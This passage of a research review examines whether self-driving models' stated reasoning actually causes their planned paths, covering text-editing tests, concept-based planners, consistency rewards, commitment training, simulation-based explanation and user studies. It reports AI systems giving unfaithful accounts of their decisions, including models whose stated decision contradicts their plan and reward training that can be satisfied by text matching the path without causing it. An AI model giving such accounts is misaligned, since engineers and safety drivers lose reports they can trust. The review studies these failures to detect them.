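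The inserted texts influenced ORION's driving, but apparently not through their meaning. A text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made ORION plan a slightly longer path, and in closed loop it drove at 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. One of ORION's own texts, which recommended keeping speed, made it slow down. It slowed down by almost the same amount when the researchers shuffled the words of that text into nonsense. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" roughly doubled the effect, and 150 repetitions shortened the three-second path by 3.7 metres.

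Ranking the models by how well their text and actions agree would have put them in the wrong order. Part of Alpamayo-1.5's low score came from texts that still called for braking after the car had almost stopped. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats consistency between the parts of a trace as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A mismatch can therefore rule out a faithful explanation, provided the measurement is sound.

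#### A null result from one scene

The finding that stated reasons have no influence comes from a small part of *CausalDriveBench*. Chembu and colleagues took one scene, replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible behaviour, and masked different inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change under any of the masks. Another model, OpenREAD, was unaffected by the text as long as it had the images.

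Chembu and colleagues call this an existence proof, meaning it shows that the text can fail to affect the driving, not that it usually does. This is compatible with the other studies. In the scene they chose, the images alone might have determined the driving, as the stopped car did in the simulator. The scene also came from nuScenes, which doesn't use Alpamayo's input format.

It is harder to explain why the text made no difference even with other inputs masked. The action expert might have relied on the car's recent motion, or the new text might never have reached it, since it uses a cache that the software has to recompute after every edit. A test that finds no effect is convincing only if the same set-up can detect an effect somewhere. The KAIST and Uber studies detected effects in Alpamayo-1.5, so at least their edits reached the action expert.

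Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes and how accurately it planned. This doesn't settle whether a model's stated reasons cause its driving, because a model could answer such questions poorly, plan well, and still use its own text when it plans.

#### Foggy cameras and changed reasons

In their main experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images and compared Alpamayo-R1's output before and after. They did not edit any text. The path deviated by an average of 4.13 metres when the text stayed exactly the same and 21.82 metres, 5.3 times as much, when any word changed.

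These distances look enormous because they are not averages along the path. The measure squares the gap at each of the 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. The equivalent gap at a typical point is

$$\frac{21.82}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 2.7 \text{ metres}$$

with a changed text, and about 0.5 metres with the same text.

The researchers themselves describe the link as a correlation. Bad images could disturb the text and the path separately. The strength of the fog or noise can't fully explain the link, because the link also appeared among clips with the same disturbance, where the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 13.5. But some scenes are harder than others, and both outputs may change easily in a hard scene.

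The random numbers could also have inflated the ratio. The researchers used the same seed before and after, but the model uses up random numbers as it picks words. If the new text is longer or shorter, and the software doesn't reset the sequence, the action expert starts from different random numbers and may plan a different path whatever the words mean.

A second experiment comes closer to intervening on the text. The researchers stopped the model from generating its reasoning by limiting its output to a single token, and the average distance between its path and the human driver's rose from 2.06 metres to 2.33. They acknowledge that this isn't a pure test of reasoning. The result fits the KAIST finding that deleting Alpamayo-R1's text moves its path a little.

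A correlation can still be useful as a warning. A change in the text flagged 65% of the cases in which the path deviated by more than 5 metres on the study's measure, with false alarms in 10% of the others. However, detecting a change requires a clean version of the same image, which a car driving in fog doesn't have.

Mayumu and colleagues have also studied Alpamayo-R1. Yu and colleagues report that Mayumu's team used keywords and simple rules about motion to measure whether the text names real objects and actions, whether it matches the path, and how sensitive it is to disturbances. The first two measures concern correctness and agreement, so they can't show whether the text caused the path.

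#### Which Alpamayo-R1?

NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the reasoning and the action, and Yu and colleagues describe the model the same way. But Manalu and colleagues, who ran the released model, say it had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, who also downloaded it, attribute its weak response to the lack of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA most likely released a version without that last stage of training. If so, tests of the released model don't apply to the fully trained one.

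Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to text than Alpamayo-R1, but its added reinforcement learning may not be the only reason. In the Uber tests, the two stopping texts moved Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. The paper calls the effects on Alpamayo-R1 three to five times weaker, but on the urban road these figures are about eight and six times smaller than Alpamayo-1.5's. Manalu and colleagues say that the models differ only in the reinforcement learning stage, while the Uber team says that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and learned from more data. If the Uber team is right, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning.

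### Testing an answer given afterwards

These editing tests don't work on an answer given after the fact, because the car's path doesn't depend on it. But an engineer can treat the answer as a prediction. "I slowed because a pedestrian was about to cross" implies that the planner would have slowed less without the pedestrian. The engineer can check this by erasing the pedestrian from the planner's recorded input and running the planner again. This works even if the answer came from a separate commentator, because the test changes the planner's input, not the answer.

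Comparing answers with an answer key is easier, but it doesn't test whether the stated reasons cause the driving. *CausalDriveBench* includes 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car. It distinguishes active causes, such as a green light that lets the car proceed, from dormant ones, such as a pedestrian who would matter only after stepping into the road, and from distractors, such as a parked van. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, counting answers that the software couldn't parse as wrong, while guessing would have scored about 46%. The key describes what caused a human driver's behaviour in the recording. Alpamayo-1.5's own planner might respond to different things, and an answer that described them faithfully would then be marked wrong.

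In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (September 2026), Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim asked ten VLMs to report which of two inputs had determined their answer, then removed each input in turn to check whether the report was true. One of the four tasks used 55 driving questions with images from six cameras, which the researchers split into two sets of three. For each question, only one set included the camera that a human annotator had marked as showing the answer.

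Let $w$ be the model's answer with all six cameras, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ its answers with only set $A$ or only set $B$. The cameras that were enough to produce the answer are

$$\delta = \{\, m \in \{A, B\} : a_m = w \,\}$$

If $\delta$ contains only $A$, set $A$ was enough and set $B$ was not. If it contains both, either set was enough. If it is empty, the model needed all six cameras. The researchers computed $\delta$ twice, once from the answers the model reported it would have given and once from the answers it actually gave.

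In the driving task, the models' reports implied that either set of cameras would have been enough for 41% of the questions, but either set produced the same answer for 59%. The models therefore too often attributed an answer to one particular set when they would have given the same answer without it. One of the two sets never included the marked camera, so for most questions the models gave the same answer with or without the evidence.

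The researchers then gave the models only one set of cameras and asked whether the missing cameras would change their answer. On the driving questions, the answer changed in a typical 29% of cases when the cameras were restored, but the typical rate the models predicted was below 10% on every task. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the prompt, in which the researchers told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two of the models, those models predicted changes more often on a task about films, but in most of the reworded tests they still predicted fewer changes than actually occurred.

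This part used only 55 driving questions, and Javadov and colleagues call it a targeted probe. They tested general-purpose VLMs, and the reports were about the models' answers, not a planner's decisions. A driving VLA might do better, but that would need the same test. An engineer could ask it which camera made the car slow down, blank each camera in the planner's input, and compare the effects with the answer.

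Another option is to ask the model for a rule and check whether it follows it. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), people and VLMs stated how much of an object must be a given colour before they would call it that colour, then judged images with different amounts of colour. The people followed their rules, but the VLMs did not. For a car, one could ask how close to the kerb a pedestrian must be before the car slows, then move a simulated pedestrian towards the kerb in small steps and see where the planner begins to brake.

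*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) also relies only on inputs and outputs. The researchers asked a VLM whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety and fairness, in the prompt. They then varied the circumstances, including the time before an oncoming vehicle would arrive and how long the car had been waiting. The reasons moved the model's decisions towards those that experts recommended, but the model responded to some circumstances more than others. This shows that reasons supplied by a person can influence a decision, but not that the reasons in the model's own explanation did so.

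## Making the planner depend on its explanation

The editing tests showed that a driving VLA can plan much the same path whatever its text states. To try to prevent this, engineers can design the planner to choose its path using only named concepts, or train its text and path to agree. They can also stop relying on the model's own account and instead have software rerun the planner with part of the scene changed.

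### A planner that decides by named concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, mostly at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, presented the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). *Nature* published the journal version under the same title on 2 September 2026.

Motional's planner contains no language model and doesn't process camera images directly. A separate perception module gives it a description of the objects around the car, and it then works in four steps:

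1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories.
2. It combines each candidate $\tau_i$ with the scene into a list of numbers, $z_i$.
3. A final layer turns $z_i$ into a reward, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving.
4. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

The reasons for the choice are somewhere in $z_i$, which nobody can read. CW-Net therefore replaces the final layer with two new ones. A concept classifier, $C$, turns $z_i$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, $R'$, receives only those scores:

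$$r'_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

The researchers trained the two new layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned from traffic situations labelled by type, while the reward layer learned to pick the same trajectories as the original planner, which had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a figure of 130 million example scenes for CW-Net. On the road, a screen shows the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

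The change had almost no effect on driving quality in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, where every measure stayed within 1% of the original planner's result. In the preprint, the classifier caught 77% of the situations it should have, averaged over the concepts, but only 23% of its detections were right.

### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car and tested it on closed sites with an experienced safety driver. In three situations, the concept scores suggested that the driver had misunderstood why the car stopped.

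In one situation, the car kept stopping just before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, and there were cars parked nearby. When the driver manually moved the car away from them, the score fell and the car set off again. This supports the explanation, but the researchers used a variant of CW-Net's architecture here, so the result is weaker evidence for the design described above.

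In another case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the stop, although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and scores. The explanation that the car was approaching a stopped vehicle was therefore wrong about the road but apparently faithful to the planner.

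Removing the cone showed that the cone was not needed for the stop. It did not show that the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept was responsible, because the reward layer uses all the scores. Engineers could test this by holding that concept's score low and checking whether the planner still chose to stop.

The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had reason to think that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" score never reached 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving from lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories on which the car would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

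The driver was right to be more careful, but a low score alone could not have proved it, because a classifier that was bad at recognising cyclists would have produced the same score. The case also shows that CW-Net's explanations cover only the planner. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes for Motional that if the car brakes, it is because a concept triggered it. Here no concept triggered the braking, because a system outside the planner stopped the car.

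The researchers then described the three situations to 120 people online. One group received CW-Net's explanation and a control group received a generic one. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was much lower with CW-Net's explanation (3.37) than with the generic one (5.46). However, CW-Net's explanations directly contradicted the driver's belief, so this mainly shows that people accepted them. A false explanation that contradicted the driver might have lowered agreement just as much.

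Asking people to predict what the car will do next is a better test of their understanding. MIT reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, but it doesn't say by how much.

### What a concept score can carry

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer has no other input. This is a stronger guarantee than any driving VLA offers, but it covers only the scores, not the accuracy of their labels.

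Because a score is a number, it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the "close to cyclist" score is 0.31 for one candidate trajectory and 0.32 for another. A person would read both as "probably no cyclist", but the reward layer could have learned to use the difference to tell a smooth path from a jerky one.

CW-Net probably has to do something like this. The candidate trajectories all belong to the same scene, so a label for the type of scene can't by itself show which is best. To choose between them as well as before, the planner needs scores that also carry information about the trajectories. Some concepts could carry this information as part of their stated meaning, since one path may approach a stopped vehicle and another may not. But a short list of scene types is unlikely to contain everything a good driver needs, yet CW-Net lost less than 1% in driving quality.

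The classifier's low precision supports the same conclusion. If most detections of a concept come from scenes that don't contain it, the concept's name poorly describes what the score responds to, unless many of the labels are wrong.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tested this on a task with three concepts: straight, left and right. It measured how much of the effect on the action passed through the active concept. For CW-Net the share was 33.1%, about what an even split among the three would give. CW-Net could still predict the concepts with roughly 90% accuracy, so accurate predictions did not make its actions depend mainly on the active concept.

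The same study's alternative, CCW-Net, sent 89.8% of the effect through the active concept. Special training losses were meant to produce this, but a version without them reached 87.5%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. CCW-Net was also less accurate at predicting actions, with an error of 0.0419 against 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both completed the task. A planner that can't pass extra information through its concept scores has less information for choosing actions. The result may not hold to the same degree for Motional's planner, whose concepts and task are different, but CW-Net's causal faithfulness needs to be measured there in the same way before anyone relies on it.

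The other limit is that CW-Net can't answer questions about anything outside its list of concepts, and it can't explain the concepts themselves. After the stop beside the cone, an engineer would want to know what the planner had mistaken for a vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training examples with stopped vehicles, but not why the planner treats it as similar.

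At the zebra crossing, the screen might show high scores for both a pedestrian and a braking vehicle without revealing which one made the car slow. An engineer could test this by setting one score to zero, recomputing the rewards and seeing whether the choice changes. The test takes very little computation and doesn't require editing images. It would also expose scores that carry hidden information, because changing them would affect the car's choices in ways that their labels don't explain.

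### Rewarding text and path for agreeing

Developers of driving VLAs want to keep free text, so they have tried to use training to tie the text to the planned path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning with rewards for the quality of the reasoning (as judged by a large reasoning model), the consistency between the reasoning and the action, and the quality of the trajectory.

The weakness of a consistency reward shows up in how reinforcement learning distributes it. In the simplest version, the training step for a text-first model is

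$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r \,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(a \mid c, x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the scene, $c$ the text, $a$ the trajectory and $r$ the total reward. A high reward makes both the text and the trajectory more likely in future. Nothing in the formula requires the trajectory to become more dependent on the text. The model can earn the reward just as well by learning to write whatever matches the path it would have planned anyway.

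Suppose the human driver slowed at the zebra crossing, and the model has already learned from the images to slow there. If the model writes "keep speed", its consistency reward is low. It could raise that reward by keeping its speed, but it would then lose the trajectory reward. It is easier to write "slow down", which makes the text a better description of the path without changing the path.

This reward does even less to improve the stated reason. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the vehicle ahead" both match a path that slows, so a check on the manoeuvre would reward them equally. Vague text would also rarely be penalised, since few paths contradict "proceed with caution".

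A consistency reward can still be useful, because text that matches the path gives people accurate information about what the car is about to do. The reward may also make the planner depend more on the text. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained this way, responded more to edited text than the released Alpamayo-R1 did, though the two models may differ in other ways.

Rewarding consistency may have side effects. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower on their questions about causes than the model it was built from. They name the consistency reward as a probable cause, because it penalises reasoning that departs from explanations of typical driving, even if that reasoning would be right for an unusual question. OpenREAD, another model trained with reinforcement learning, lost only 2.3 points, and its rewards included one for answering questions well. But the two models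 differ in much more than their rewards. Alpamayo-1.5 also lost marks for answers that the software couldn't parse, so part of the drop may be due to formatting. Retraining Alpamayo-1.5 without the consistency reward would be a fairer test.

#### Better paths, not always better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning had changed the Alpamayo models. They compared the output of a version trained only on examples with that of a version also trained with reinforcement learning, using 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

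The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved. But the path often improved when the reasoning was no better, and even when the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. When the two versions gave similar reasoning, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not that reasoning fitted the scene.

One would expect this if the model can improve its driving without relying on the text it writes. It isn't proof, because the study compared outputs without editing any text, and 200 samples leave few in each category. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

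Their remedy was to train a VLM critic, called Pinocchio, to check more of the chain. It examines five links: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path carries out both the decision and the justification. They then used its verdicts as a reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the critic's training data and agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

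The table shows results for a separate driving model trained on American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones. ADE is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

| What the training rewarded | ADE in metres | Texts consistent on all five links |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (learning from examples only) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning, as judged by a VLM | 4.28 | 57.5% |
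| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy alone, while path error rose by about 4%. Nearly four in ten texts still failed at least one link. The measurement also favours Pinocchio, because Gemini judged the final results and had supplied the labels for the critic used to train it.

A small test on unusual hazards gave weak evidence of a practical benefit. The researchers used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately in both its text and its path in five scenes (7.6%), against three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes.

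Checking five links leaves less room for bad reasoning than checking one, but Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still pass every check without its path depending on the text.

### Decisions that the path has to follow

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) trains its model on several paths for the same scene, to try to stop it from ignoring its stated decision and planning from the images alone.

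Their model, built at Durham University, first commits to one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A lookup table passes the decision to the part of the model that plans the path, using nothing from inside the language model. A fixed rule, $\Phi$, can recover the decision from any planned path. For example, a path counts as "stop" if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, and as "slow" if the speed falls by more than 1 metre per second without reaching a stop.

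For each training scene, software pairs the human driver's path with the decision the driver made. It then creates paths for the other decisions by changing the speed along the same route, and discards any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. At the zebra crossing, the same images might appear with one path that slows and another that stops. Only the commitment distinguishes the two cases, so the planner has to use it to produce the right path.

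The researchers measured the share of moments at which the planned path did not match the stated decision:

$$\text{say-do gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(a_t) \neq d_t\big]$$

Here $d_t$ is the decision stated at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the planned path, and the bracket equals 1 when the two disagree. The gap was 1.8% for Commit2Drive on ten simulated routes and 83.5% for MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar structure. In one pedestrian-crossing scene, MindDrive's stated decision was repeatedly to keep a slow or moderate speed, but its planned path had the car accelerate, and the car hit the pedestrian.

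The researchers also forced the decision to a different value. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, while MindDrive's followed it 27% to 30% of the time. Training Commit2Drive without the extra paths raised its say-do gap from 2% to 25%, which supports the researchers' account of why the method works.

Making the planner follow its stated decision doesn't seem to harm the driving. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.9% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive on the same equipment and 55.1% in MindDrive's own published results. The risk is that the planner may follow a wrong decision. When MindDrive's decision and path conflicted on recorded driving, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by taking their decision labels from what the human driver did next.

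Another limit of commitments is that the car replans continually, so it never carries out a whole three-second plan. Its actual movement differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time. SimLingo did better on this measure, at 21.0%, despite a say-do gap of 49.3%. SimLingo's statements might therefore be more useful for predicting what the car will do over the next few seconds, even though they are a worse guide to its plans.

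The other limit matters more for answering "Why did you slow down?" Only the decision and its target go through the lookup table. A sentence about slowing for a pedestrian becomes "slow" and a speed, and the planner would receive the same code for a sentence about slowing for the vehicle ahead. The method makes the path depend on the stated decision, but it doesn't establish whether the stated reason helped cause that decision.

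### Answering by running the planner again

Rerunning the planner can produce an explanation as well as check one. The University of Edinburgh's *Trusting an autonomous vehicle to make the right decisions* (2024) describes a project to build a conversational system that does this. A person would ask about a manoeuvre in ordinary language, and the system would answer by running alternative situations through the vehicle's own planning process.

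The project's four members also developed a method called CEMA, described in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023). When someone asks a question such as "Why did you change lanes?", an interface first translates it into a precise description of the manoeuvre. CEMA then simulates many ways the traffic could have developed from a moment before the manoeuvre began. The car changes lanes in some of these simulations but not in others.

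CEMA looks for two kinds of explanation. To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, it compares the outcomes of the two groups of worlds:

$$w = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid y = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid y = 0\,]$$

In this formula, $y$ is 1 if the car changed lanes and 0 if it did not, and $r$ is a list of the car's objectives, such as a short journey and no collisions. CEMA states the objective with the largest difference as the purpose of the manoeuvre. To find which behaviours of the other vehicles led to the manoeuvre, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts $y$ from those behaviours, and ranks them by their weight.

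In the paper's example, another vehicle cuts in and starts to slow. When asked "Why did you change lanes?", the system answers "To decrease the time to reach the goal." When asked "Why was changing lanes faster?", it answers that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. Both answers are based on comparing simulated outcomes, unlike LINGO-1's remark about parked cars.

In tests on simulated driving, CEMA picked causes that agreed with experts' explanations, even with many other vehicles around. On average, participants in a user study rated its explanations at least as highly as those written by other people.

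#### The zebra crossing again

Suppose a car slows at a zebra crossing while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and the vehicle ahead brakes. Software could rerun the planner 100 times in each of four versions of the scene. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Pedestrian waiting | Vehicle ahead brakes | Runs in which the car slows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98 |
| No | Yes | 97 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
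| No | No | 3 |

Removing the pedestrian changes the result in one run, while keeping the vehicle ahead from braking changes it in 78. The answer should therefore be "The car slowed because the vehicle ahead was braking, and would have slowed without the pedestrian." The third row also shows a serious fault, which is that the planner fails to slow for a waiting pedestrian in 80 runs out of 100 when no vehicle ahead is braking. An engineer who had accepted the explanation "because a pedestrian is about to cross" would have missed this fault.

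CEMA's own procedure could give a less clear result here because it relies on correlation across its simulated worlds. Drivers usually brake when a pedestrian steps forward, so the two would tend to occur together, and the statistical model might attribute part of the effect to each. Changing each one separately, as in the table, avoids this problem.

The language model in such a system only has to translate the question into a change to the scene and turn the result into a sentence. It can get either step wrong, for instance by translating a question about slowing down into a test of a full stop, so the software should show the comparison it ran along with the answer.

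The answer is also only as reliable as the simulation. Gyevnar and colleagues need a model that predicts how all road users will move, including the car. If that model differs from the planner that was driving, the answer explains the model's behavior rather than the planner's. Rerunning the real planner solves this, and is fairly easy when the planner's input is a list of objects, as Motional's is. A planner that works from camera images needs realistic images of the street without the pedestrian, and flaws in those images may affect its decisions.

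### Choosing between them

| Method | What it ties to the driving | Questions it can answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | The scores, though perhaps not their labels | Which listed concepts were active | Labelled scenes, and some accuracy if the labels have to be honest |
| Consistency reward | Nothing for certain | Any, in free text | An extra stage of training |
| Commitments | The stated speed decision | What the car plans to do | Extra training paths |
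| Simulation | The measured effect of each change | Any that someone can turn into a change to the scene | Many runs per question, and a realistic simulator |

Simulation is the method most likely to give faithful explanations because it measures what the planner does instead of asking the model to describe itself. It can also answer questions nobody foresaw, such as "Would you have stopped if it had been raining?", if the simulator can produce rain.

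But it is slow. Zhang and colleagues report that Commit2Drive takes about 260 milliseconds per planning step on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 400 runs in the zebra-crossing example would take about 17 minutes if each lasted five seconds with two plans a second, not counting the time to draw the scenes. More hardware would shorten this, and a clear-cut case might need fewer runs. The delay is acceptable for an engineer, but probably too long for a passenger who has just felt the car brake.

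Concept scores and commitments are available while the car is driving, so they could provide a quick answer to be checked later in simulation. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rises before an unexplained stop, the engineer knows which change to try first. The check is possible only if the car saved the planner's exact inputs and the company kept the software version that was running.

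## What explanations do for passengers and safety drivers

A safety driver has to take over on the few occasions when the car can't cope, and leave it alone the rest of the time. An explanation makes the drive safer if it helps the driver tell these occasions apart. In symbols, it should raise

$$P(\text{driver takes over} \mid \text{car about to fail})$$

without raising

$$P(\text{driver takes over} \mid \text{car coping})$$

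An explanation that only reassures the driver reduces both necessary and needless takeovers. Suppose the car fails in 10 of 1,000 awkward situations, and the driver catches 8 of the failures. If reassuring commentary relaxes the driver enough to catch only 6, the number of uncaught failures doubles from 2 to 4. The driver would still report more trust and make fewer needless takeovers.

Studies measure stated trust and comfort with questionnaires. Reliance can mean what people do, such as leaving the car in control, but it often means what they say they would do. Some researchers test understanding with a quiz, and a few ask people to predict what the car will do next. MIT reports that CW-Net's explanations helped people make these predictions. Prediction and actual takeovers matter most for a safety driver. Stated trust is weak evidence of safety unless someone compares it with how well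 the car drives. Comfort mainly affects whether a passenger with no controls will ride again.

### What to say, and when

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested short spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students steered, but the car braked by itself for hazards such as a jaywalker or debris. Just before it braked, one group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

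Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message, although true, made the car seem to be in charge, so the students became passive even about steering, which was still their job.

The effect may be fragile, because road-edge excursions were the only one of six driving measures to show a significant difference. The car braked for real hazards, so the experiment couldn't test whether any message helps a driver notice a hazard the car has missed. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers anxious, but this is doubtful because, by the paper's own description of its scale, the scores indicate the opposite.

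Timing seems to matter too. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts, and that those given afterwards "don't seem to do much". Answering "Why did you slow down?" would therefore do little to build trust, because the car has already acted, but it could still help the person predict what the car will do next time.

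Even well-timed explanations don't reliably raise trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that earlier studies had mixed results. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports more favourable results for explanations designed to improve situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is around the car and what is about to happen. Trust rose, and drivers also judged the car's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations with the help of the explanations, which is a more useful measure than trust.

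*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study on a real road in which users preferred explanations at risky moments to continuous ones. According to the paper, continuous explanations can also overload a driver who is supposed to be watching the road.

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested how much an in-car voice can leave out. They used virtual-reality headsets to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Under one policy, the voice announced each event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Everyone tried both policies, both while watching the road and while using a phone. The passenger's activity matters because someone looking at a phone may feel the car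 brake without seeing the pedestrian who stepped out.

Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but their trust in it was no different, so designers can probably cut many messages without losing trust. The messages were prerecorded, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a language model that sometimes gets things wrong.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

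In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied such mistakes by keeping the driving the same and changing only the explanation. They recruited 232 people online to watch videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with a different explanation each time. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right".

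| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half from the first column to the last, although the driving was identical. When an explanation gave the wrong action, confidence was about 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused a crash.

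Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but whether the viewers' reaction was reasonable depends on where the explanation came from. If a driving VLA mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist in its text, the same mistake may affect its planning, so lower confidence makes sense. If a separate commentator makes that mistake, it is no evidence about the planner, and a safety driver who lost confidence because of it might take over from a car that was driving correctly. Someone sitting in the car cannot tell which kind of system it uses.

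The design may explain part of the drop, since participants who see the same drive three times will notice that only the words have changed. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6, and rated videos instead of riding in a car. Nobody watched the scenes without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that an accurate explanation is better than none.

A viewer could spot all of these errors by looking at the road. In the zebra-crossing case where the pedestrian is real but the planner slowed for the vehicle ahead, "because a pedestrian is about to cross" would have counted as accurate, so the passenger would have had no reason to mark it down. People can therefore penalize a car for explanations that are visibly wrong, but they can't detect an unfaithful explanation that fits the scene and misstates why the car acted.

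Explanations that sound right may even raise trust when they shouldn't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which is about AI in general, cites evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In a neuroradiology study, detailed and fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Among other remedies, the paper proposes making users stop and ask why the AI might be wrong. A safety driver with a second or two to react couldn't do that, though an engineer reviewing a recording could.

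### When people can ask anything

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 participants videos of ordinary drives, near-crashes and crashes, and let them ask the car their own questions. A researcher secretly typed the car's replies. The participants asked more than 300 questions, but few or none about the uneventful drives. About 24% of the questions were attempts to repair trust after something had gone wrong, such as "Was anyone hurt?", and another 23% were about what the car can do and how it works. A further 18.5% challenged the car's decisions, and some of these were really instructions, such as "Can you slow down?"

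In a second experiment, with 83 different participants, a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family answered questions. After each near-crash or crash, participants took a quiz on what had happened. Some had received no explanation, some had read a prepared text, some had been able to ask the model questions, and some had been able to do both.

| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
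| Questions only | 58.3 |
| Prepared text only | 65.1 |
| Prepared text and questions | 65.1 |

Being able to ask questions made no statistically detectable difference to the quiz scores. About 95% of the model's answers about the scenes were correct, so the model wasn't the main problem. But only 42% of the questions from the questions-only group were about the scene, and Molaei and colleagues think these participants didn't ask enough to understand it. The comparison also favours the prepared text, because the researchers wrote the text and the quiz from the same expert notes. Even so, the comparison suggests that a car should offer a short account of an incident before taking questions.

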